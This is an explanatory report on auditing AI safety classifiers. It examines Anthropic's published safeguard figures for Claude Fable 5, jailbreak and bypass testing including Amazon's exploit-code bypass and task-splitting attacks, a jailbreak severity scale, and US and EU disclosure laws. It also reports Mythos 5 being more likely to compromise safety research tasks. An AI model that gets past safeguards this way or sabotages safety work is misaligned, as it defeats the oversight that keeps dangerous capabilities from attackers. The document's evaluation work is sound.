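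Companies have adopted parts of the approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) said that some developers had begun exploring ways to turn safeguard evaluations into estimates of residual risk. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but not a full safety case. Anthropic has since adopted the format Greenblatt prefers, and its first risk report is 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

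## A worked audit: the public figures for Claude Fable 5

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic published five prominent figures about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. During the same months, Amazon researchers got past those safeguards, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks, and Anthropic changed both its classifiers and its rules about what they should block. All five figures may be accurate, but each supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to.

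### June to September 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. A few partners get Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls after learning of Amazon's report, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day with a new classifier |
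| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity safeguards |

The 12 June order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The five figures use different units and samples:

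| Figure | What it counts | Sample | What to ask for alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Sessions of any length | "Early data" at launch | Rates by topic, and recall |
| No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Hours of testing | Participants in a bug bounty | Testers' skill, and any narrower bypasses |
| Bypass blocked in over 99% of cases | Attempts using one technique | Not described in the announcement | Recall on variants, and the rise in false positives |
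| Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Biology-related fallbacks | Anthropic's own testing | Recall before and after |
| 60% fewer cyber false positives | False positives, or interventions per session | Claude Code users, for the per-session version | The effect of the new rules, and recall under the old ones |

### What counts as a mistake

Several of these figures depend on which blocks Anthropic regards as errors. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The term "exploit" in the second row means code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.

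| Category | Example | Policy for Fable 5 at its relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

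Blocks inside the margin are deliberate, but users see them as mistakes. Anthropic's description of the margin calls blocks on benign requests false positives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and mentions the margin's precautionary blocks separately. If a classifier blocks 100 benign requests and 70 of those blocks are intended, it has 100 false positives by the first definition and 30 by the second.

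The margin helps most with harmful requests that look slightly suspicious and does little about those that look clearly safe, because they fall outside it.

### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

On launch day, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Nearly all of those sessions must therefore have come from people who had access to the model before the public did.

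A session might be one question or a day of automated coding. At a 5% rate, someone with ten sessions a week would have at least one fallback in about 40% of weeks, if sessions are independent. A count of fallbacks could also leave out businesses whose software receives refusals instead. Anthropic's June system card (2026) describes refusals as the default.

Independent testers saw much higher rates on some tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected several of their results:

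| Test | Share of tasks refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | at least 38% |
| ProgramBench, a programming test | 100% |

The GPQA figure follows from two scores in the article. The testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference, 37.62 percentage points, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the questions.

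The fallback rate can average under 5% of sessions and still be 100% on one benchmark, because tasks like those in ProgramBench may make up a tiny share of sessions. Anthropic also later said that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If nearly every session involving biology triggered a fallback, those sessions must have made up less than about 5% of the early data. The low average therefore depends on what people were using the model for as well as on how precise the classifier was.

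How much each fallback affects the user also varies. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, gives ProgramBench scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. A user whose requests all went to Opus 4.8 would have lost about five points, while a business with no fallback configured would have received no answers.

An auditor can conclude only that fewer than 1 in 20 early sessions triggered the safeguards. The auditor can't use this figure to predict the rate for a biologist or a security engineer, and it contains no information about missed attacks.

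### Over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's launch post also reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which similar testers would find universal jailbreaks is about one per 333 hours.

That limit is not very reassuring. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration of its classifiers, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 were equally vulnerable, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 76% (e^(−1,000/3,700)). The bounty therefore can't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than the 2025 system, although it may well be.

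The same launch post says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". Although this was only partial progress, the fact that specialists made it in a short time is better evidence about a skilled attacker than many hours of testing by a mixed group. To judge how serious this was, an auditor would need to know how long AISI spent, which tasks its method worked on and whether Anthropic changed the classifiers afterwards.

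Two other tests, both using known techniques, had more favourable results. In one, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. In the other, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks.

The word "universal" also limits the claim. Within three days of launch, the government had acted on Amazon's report of a bypass, yet the bounty result remained true. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method gave access to one kind of behaviour. Participants in a bounty that reports only universal jailbreaks can find many such methods without changing the headline result.

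An auditor can conclude only that the participants found no single method that worked for most harmful requests. Any claim about narrower bypasses would need a separate count of them.

### Two readings of Amazon's bypass

The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Those facts provide a reasonable argument for government action. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safeguards were supposed to keep that ability from the public, and somebody had got past them. A method that unlocks one blocked behaviour may unlock others, and on 12 June it was unclear how much this one could unlock. Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence, and waiting for that review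 before acting could have left a more serious weakness open to attackers.

That is an argument for acting, but the government may have had different reasons. Anthropic says only that the directive came after the government learned of the report.

Anthropic regards the bypass as a minor breach of the safety margin. It says the technique gave access to routine defensive work that the classifiers had blocked as a precaution. It also points out that weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration.

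The comparison with weaker models covers only the answers in Amazon's report. To find out how widely the technique worked, testers would have to apply it to high-risk and prohibited requests with the original classifier in place. If it failed on nearly all of them, that would support the view that the breach was minor. If it worked on many, the government's caution would look justified even though the first examples were harmless.

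The form of the government's response is harder to defend on either reading, because the order restricted access by nationality and an American attacker could have used the same bypass.

Anthropic also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Because this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, an auditor should ask CAISI for its own findings, including which attacks it tried, for how long and with what success rate. The praise also covers the old safeguards, so a system can receive it despite a minor breach or a known weakness.

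### One technique blocked in over 99% of cases

Anthropic says the classifier it trained after Amazon's report blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts. An evaluator would need 299 attempts with no successes, or about 775 with three successes, to show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of attempts fail. These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent, so repeating a few prompts hundreds of times would not be enough.

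A larger test of the same technique would still leave the main question open. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 600 with the known technique and 400 with a variant that the classifier catches only 30% of the time:

| | Attempts | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known technique | 600 | 594 | 6 |
| Variant | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 714 | 286 |

The classifier still blocks 99% of attempts with the known technique, but its recall on all attempts is 71%. Recall on one technique doesn't measure recall on its variants. The classifier might have learned to recognise the underlying behaviour, in which case it would catch most variants, or it might have learned the wording of Amazon's prompts. An auditor can find out by testing it on new variants written by people who haven't seen the training data. The old attacks belong in the test too, because when Tehabsim and colleagues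 retrained a detector on one family of attacks, its recall on other families fell.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more benign coding requests the new classifier flags, so nobody can weigh that cost against the protection it adds.

The 99% figure supports the conclusion that Anthropic largely closed the reported route, but an auditor could not use it as the recall value when estimating residual harm.

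### The proposed severity scale

To make disputes like this one easier to settle, Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
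| Breadth | On how many distinct tasks does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The four scores combine into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the calculation seems to understate the risk, for example because the developer has no quick fix.

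Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. According to Anthropic's account of Amazon's bypass, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. That implies zero capability gain, so the bypass would be CJS-0 regardless of how easy it was to use or how many people knew about it.

This rule makes sense for a jailbreak whose reach testers have explored, but for a new one it relies heavily on the first few examples. Suppose a researcher reports a method after using it to find three simple flaws. Capability gain is zero, so scoring stops before anyone has to consider breadth. If the same method would also have produced advanced exploits, the correct level could be CJS-3 or CJS-4. A safer procedure would give new reports a provisional level and assign CJS-0 only after testers had tried the method on harder requests.

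The scale rates jailbreaks, not classifiers, so it can't replace recall or a measure of attack effort. It does separate whether someone got past the safeguards from whether doing so gave them anything dangerous, two questions that were easy to confuse in June.

### Biology fallbacks down about 85%

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it. Fable 5 would now answer more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but would still send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

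Three weeks later, in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the change as an 85% drop in how often the biology safeguards fire for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those for professional research.

Both published figures can be right if research made up a very small share of biology fallbacks at launch, which is plausible for a product with many ordinary users. With a larger share, the figures would disagree. Suppose 100 biology fallbacks at launch included 90 for everyday questions and 10 for research, and the research requests still trigger the classifier. An 85% cut in everyday fallbacks leaves 13.5, for a total of 23.5, so biology fallbacks as a whole have fallen by only 76.5%. For the total to fall by 85%, everyday fallbacks would have to fall by about 94%. The two figures could also come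 from different samples.

A bigger problem is that the announcement gives no recall. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 99% or 80%. Here are two invented outcomes for a service that receives 100 harmful biology requests:

| | At launch | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests flagged | 10,000 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
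| Harmful requests flagged | 98 | 97 | 60 |
| Total fallbacks | 10,098 | 1,547 | 1,510 |
| Reduction in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |
| Harmful requests missed | 2 | 3 | 40 |

Updates A and B have the same reported reduction, but Update A is a clear improvement, while Update B misses 20 times as many harmful requests as the original classifier.

Anthropic's description of the work makes something like Update A more likely than just a looser threshold, because better training data can reduce false positives without reducing recall. Testing both versions on the same harmful requests would show whether recall fell. Until Anthropic publishes that comparison, the 85% is evidence about convenience for users, not safety.

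### 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives

The announcement of Fable 5.1 contains two versions of the last figure. Near the top, it says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Further down, it says users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the second version. The two versions measure different things, because interventions can include correct ones as well as false positives.

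Anthropic also says that part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, although it still may not develop exploits. To see how much such a change can matter, suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times in 1,000 sessions:

| Reason for the intervention | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in source code | 40 | 0 |
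| Routine coding, flagged by mistake | 50 | 30 |
| Tasks that Anthropic still wants to block | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

In this invented example, interventions fall by 60%, but the classifier's mistakes on routine coding fall by only 40%. Two-thirds of the total reduction comes from permitting a task that Anthropic used to block. Anthropic could supply the real numbers by running the new classifier on old traffic and sorting the results by category.

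The new rule can also change recall even if the same requests get through. Suppose Anthropic wanted to block 100 requests in June, 20 of which seek hard-to-find flaws in source code. If Fable 5.1 allows those 20 and blocks the rest, its recall is 80% under the June rules and 100% under the September rules, which permit those 20.

The new rule is a defensible decision about risk, although it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. It allows the model to look for flaws but not to build exploits. In one test in the Fable 5.1 system card, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already allowed to look for them in source code. Mythos 5.1 was much better at building exploits, reaching the highest level on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5. The rule therefore restricts the model where it adds most to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

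The system card provides better evidence that accuracy also improved. Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and ran several safeguards on them. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. The sessions involved work such as secure coding and fixing known flaws, which Anthropic never meant to block, so the new rule explains little of the difference. The comparison is weaker because the traffic came from users of other models and the language model may have made mistakes in picking the sessions.

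A 60% reduction can also leave many interventions in specialised work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 23 of 267 tasks needed a fallback.

### Whether Fable 5.1 became easier to misuse

Unlike the biology announcement, the Fable 5.1 system card reports recall. It says the classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they catch essentially all of the requests. The test can't contain many requests to find flaws in source code, since Fable 5.1 allows those. A saturated test also can't show how much better or worse the next version is. If the test contained 300 independent requests and the classifiers caught every one, the true miss rate could still be 1%.

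To simulate attackers who adapt, Anthropic used a language model that could make up to 400 calls to Fable 5.1, see when the safeguards blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it retested the older models too. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Outside testers found few clear failures. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for the second result is 0.2% to 7%. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one every 25 hours.

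Anthropic says the September testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than the one in June, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The system card describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find could fall below that level, so an auditor should ask whether Anthropic knows of any jailbreaks at CJS-3.

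The Trajectory Labs results also show how much a count of failures depends on the rules. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that in the other 10 the testers had split a harmful task into requests that its policy allows individually. A per-request recall figure would count each of those requests as correctly passed. Yet four of the 10 sessions ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

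Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1. In June, it tested a similar claim by giving the same task to eight other models. Running weaker models alone on the tasks from those four sessions would show whether Fable 5.1 had made the exploits easier to build.

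## What to require from a developer and how to word the finding

Anthropic could use its own records to answer many of the open questions about Fable 5's safeguards, such as how many attempts the "over 99%" figure is based on. The law determines whether a regulator or auditor can make a developer answer.

### What the law lets an auditor demand

The laws below mostly require developers to describe how they manage risk, and some penalise developers who don't do what they described. None of them sets a minimum recall, a maximum benign refusal rate or any other required score for a classifier.

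| Text | Status | Most useful part for checking a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Documented adversarial testing |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the Act | A report on each model's risks and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow |
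| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly independent audit |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | A published safety framework |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills | Rules for certifying bodies and auditors |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | An outside auditor |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can request documents and, if those aren't enough, test a model itself. The Code of Practice (2025) lists filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand jailbreaking, and developers define how much risk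 is acceptable.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same wording. Both put the heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of third parties to assess them. The company chooses these thresholds, which concern what the model can do, not the classifier's score.

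A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a developer commits in its framework to at least 95% recall on a private test of biological-weapons requests, the state can enforce that number, whereas a commitment only to "appropriate classifiers" gives an auditor almost nothing to check.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by advertising a strict prototype's recall beside the refusal rate of a looser deployed version. It's less clear how a court would treat a figure that is accurate but incomplete.

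The definition of catastrophic risk limits which classifiers these duties cover. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a classifier that stops people from getting help with their own attacks may not be covered. The laws also exclude information that is already public in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model, so a developer can't claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

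Illinois gives auditors the strongest position. It is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, so an auditor who wants to recalculate recall should agree with the developer beforehand on which counts can be taken off-site. The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer could pass without anyone testing its classifier.

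Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Federal rules could replace the state's requirements before or after that. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, which must include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would override much state law.

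New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. New York has no audit requirement like Illinois's, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review frameworks. The centre could give New York the staff to run its own classifier tests.

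In California, SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors. The Paypers' November 2026 comparison of state laws includes SB 53 but neither of these bills, so an auditor should check their status before citing them.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor can remind a company that it signed, but can't use the accord to compel disclosure.

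### What outsiders could check about Fable 5

Without legal access, outsiders can use only what a developer publishes and what they can test as customers. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. The analysis's summary doesn't assess the classifiers' recall or refusal rates, but outsiders would face similar obstacles in reproducing those.

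The researchers could still compare the card's headlines with its details, and they found that the details under a reassuring headline included worse safety results. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. They also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about training data that contained test material, but they judged that it still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on this subject.

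The card described a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider counting refusals and fallbacks would have missed every one of these interventions. According to a later Anthropic changelog, the safeguard on requests about building advanced language models, apparently the same one, now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

Outsiders can measure refusals on tasks they choose, but they have to decide what to count. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored what a customer would receive, including refusals and fallback answers. Mythos 5 wasn't public, so none of them could test it to see what difference the safeguards made.

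| Question | Can an outsider answer it? | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system refuse a chosen set of benign tasks? | Yes | Nothing |
| How often do chosen attacks get useful answers? | Yes, unless the developer bans the testers | Permission to test |
| How much does the classifier add to the model's own refusals? | Only roughly | The same model without the classifier |
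| What would recall be at another threshold? | No | The classifier's scores |
| How many harmful requests pass in live traffic? | No | A sample of logs |

### What the developer should disclose

The next table lists what an auditor should ask for, with invented answers for a classifier that screens for fraud.

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version, threshold and every action the safeguard can take | Model 3.2, classifier threshold 0.5, blocks with no fallback | The results apply only to these settings, and some actions may be invisible to users |
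| Both metrics at that threshold | Recall 96%, benign refusal rate 0.06% | A developer can improve either one by making the other worse |
| Raw counts | 480 of 500 harmful requests and 12 of 20,000 benign ones flagged | The auditor can calculate confidence intervals |
| Sampling method | Harmful requests from 50 outside writers, benign ones drawn at random from November's traffic | It determines which requests the rates describe |
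| Results by group | 9 of 300 requests from bank fraud teams flagged | The overall rate may hide a heavy burden on a few users |
| Grader error | Missed 8% of harmful answers and flagged 3% of safe ones | The auditor can correct the attack success rate |
| Red-team terms | 20 specialists, 2,000 hours, immediate notice of blocks | Finding no jailbreak means little without knowing who looked and for how long |
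| Known failures | One technique that works in 3 of 10 attempts | Average recall can be high while an easy route remains open |
| Changes since the test | Threshold raised to 0.6 on 2 December | The result may no longer describe the system in use |

The auditor should see every item, but some shouldn't be public. A description of a working attack would help attackers, and an exact threshold might too. Raw counts and refusal rates for different groups are much less risky to publish. New York and Illinois let developers redact published documents for reasons such as security and trade secrets. The developer must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years.

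The developer should also explain why its numbers imply an acceptable level of harm. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually leaving out this explanation when they report tests of dangerous capabilities. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found a similar weakness in safety benchmarks, 79% of which reduce safety to pass or fail rates that ignore how severe each failure is. For the fraud classifier, the developer should say how much money it expects criminals to steal with the help of the 4% of requests the classifier misses.

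### What Anthropic itself recommends

Anthropic's recommendations for safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, support much of this list. In a passage Ryan quotes, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." It advises developers to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test settings so others can reproduce the results. It also recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

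Some of Anthropic's own announcements from the summer don't meet this standard, because they give percentages without recall figures or numbers of attempts. The recommendations don't bind the company, but they give it little justification for refusing an auditor who asks for these numbers. Anthropic also expects similar rigour from researchers it funds. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, asks for a precise definition of passing and failing and for measures of both harm and excessive refusal.

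The November recommendations favour testing whole conversations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and that the tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate. This can produce much higher failure rates than testing single replies, so an auditor comparing two products should check that both rates are per conversation or both are per reply.

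Business Standard also describes known biases of AI graders, which may favor longer answers or answers from the same company's models, or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. A developer that uses its own model as the grader should report that model's error rate on answers from the product under test.

### What the auditor should rerun

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as additional evidence for claims about safeguards. An auditor with limited time should repeat three kinds of test, because each can reveal errors that may not appear in the developer's documents.

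The cheapest check to require is a private test set. People outside the company write harmful requests and benign ones on the same topics, and the auditor runs them at the deployed threshold. Suppose a developer reports 99% recall on its own test of fraud requests, but the classifier catches only 480 of the auditor's 500 harmful requests. At 99% recall, the auditor would expect about 5 misses, not 20. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the developer's test was probably easier or too similar to the training data.

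The second requirement is a review of a sample of requests that the classifier passed. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete logs, because a developer choosing it could leave out a product or a group of customers, even by accident. To measure how often the reviewers miss harmful requests, the auditor can mix in 100 unmarked requests already known to be harmful. If the reviewers catch 80, they miss about 20%, and the auditor must raise the estimate of harmful requests that the classifier missed to account for this.

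The third is a short adaptive test by people who didn't work on the developer's red team. Five specialists working 40 hours each could find a serious weakness, but finding none wouldn't prove much. By the rule of three, 200 hours without a universal jailbreak is consistent with a rate as high as one every 67 hours. The auditor should use this test to look for failures, and use the developer's longer test, if its terms were sound, to estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes.

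### Whether to require a minimum recall

A regulator could avoid much of this work by requiring every classifier to reach, say, 95% recall on a standard test. Companies would know what they had to achieve, the public could compare them, and a court could tell whether a company had failed.

A rule requiring at least 95% recall would have to account for chance. On a test of 500 requests that should be caught, a classifier with a true recall of 94% would still catch at least 95% of them about one time in five. If the regulator required 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, the classifier would have to catch at least 484 of the 500.

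Tuning to the test is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer trains on requests like those in the standard test until the classifier's score rises from 88% to 96%, while recall on new attacks stays at 88%. The classifier then misses 12% of new attacks, three times the 4% its score implies. A developer could also pass by lowering the threshold until the classifier blocks large numbers of ordinary users, so a regulator that sets a minimum recall should also set a maximum benign refusal rate.

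Rotating private tests would make it much harder for developers to tune their classifiers to the test. An independent body would write new requests for each round, keep them secret until the test and retire them afterwards, because a test run through the ordinary service leaves a copy in the developer's logs. Anthropic's recommendation to use new and varied test data supports this approach.

Changing the test makes scores harder to compare, but rerunning the old classifier on the new test can correct for this. Suppose version 1 scored 95% in January and version 2 scores 92% on July's test. If version 1 scores only 88% on July's test, the new requests are harder and version 2 is four points better, despite its lower score. The developer would have to keep the old version available, and the independent body would need experts, secure storage and money for new requests.

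A regulator could reasonably use a minimum recall to reject weak classifiers, as long as it doesn't treat a pass as proof that the remaining harm is tolerable. Even a well-designed minimum doesn't limit total harm, which also depends on how many harmful requests arrive and how severe they are. The laws in New York and Illinois don't set a minimum recall, but a developer could adopt one in its framework and would then have to meet it.

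### Three model findings

Suppose the fraud service handles 200,000 requests a day. The auditor has to decide whether fraud losses will stay below $45,000 over the 90 days from 1 January 2027. The narrowest useful finding concerns only the private test:

> On 1 December 2026, Model 3.2's input classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 480 of 500 harmful fraud requests in a private test and 12 of 20,000 benign requests from November's traffic. With 95% confidence, recall is at least 94% for harmful requests drawn from the same source as the test.

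To sign this finding, the auditor needs independent test requests, checked labels, the raw counts and proof that the test used the deployed threshold. If the requests come in groups of near-copies, the 94% figure is too high.

A broader finding covers actual traffic:

> In the 90 days to 31 December 2026, the classifier passed no more than 2,250 harmful fraud requests out of about 18 million requests, with 95% confidence.

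Estimating recall on live traffic requires a random sample from the complete logs. If reviewers check 30,000 passed requests and find no misses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 10,000, or 1,800 misses among 18 million passed requests. Reviewers overlook 20% of harmful requests, so dividing by 0.8 raises the limit to 2,250. If reviewers also confirmed 8,550 harmful requests among the flags, recall was at least 79%. This minimum is well below the 94% from the private test because, even with no misses found, the log sample is too small to rule out a lower recall.

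The broadest finding is about residual harm:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, misuse of Model 3.2 by people without specialist training will add no more than $45,000 in expected fraud losses. This assumes that the classifier misses no more than 1,125 harmful requests, that each missed request adds no more than $40 in expected losses, and that no universal jailbreak becomes public.

The auditor can't sign this yet because up to 2,250 misses, at $40 each, could add $90,000 in losses, twice the limit. Reviewing 60,000 passed requests without finding a miss would lower the upper bound to 1,125 misses and bring the possible losses within the limit, although a larger sample is also more likely to contain a miss.

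The auditor would also need model tests and fraud records that support the $40 estimate, and an adaptive test showing that attackers can't easily raise the miss rate. Reviewers would have to look for frauds spread over several harmless-looking requests. If the developer can't supply this evidence, the auditor should sign the narrower findings and state that the evidence doesn't establish whether losses will stay below $45,000.

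An Illinois compliance audit can't replace any of these findings, because a developer can fully comply with its own framework even if that framework allows too much harm.

### When a finding stops applying

A finding about December's classifier remains true after the developer replaces it, but it no longer describes the system that customers use. Each finding should therefore list the events that end its use as evidence about the current system:

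| Event | Findings that need new evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the classifier or its threshold | All three |
| The developer changes the main model | Residual harm, and all three if the classifier reads the model's internal activity |
| The test requests leak | Private test, and residual harm if it relied on that test |
| The service opens to a new country, language or type of customer | Live traffic and residual harm |
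| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Live traffic and residual harm |
| Graders or reviewers prove less accurate than the audit assumed | Every finding that used their labels |
| Six months pass | All three |

The six-month limit is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because attackers and traffic can change without anyone noticing.

The auditor should put these events in the contract with the developer, because the law may not require a new report when they happen. New York and Illinois require one for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework defines what counts as substantial. Raising a classifier's threshold can sharply reduce recall without modifying the model. A yearly audit would also come too late for a product like Fable, whose safeguards Anthropic changed three times between 1 July and 1 September 2026.

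The contract could require the developer to report every classifier change before release and let the auditor run a fresh private test within a few days. Reviewing another sample of logs takes longer because customers first have to use the new version. In the meantime, the auditor could renew the finding about the private test and suspend the other two findings.
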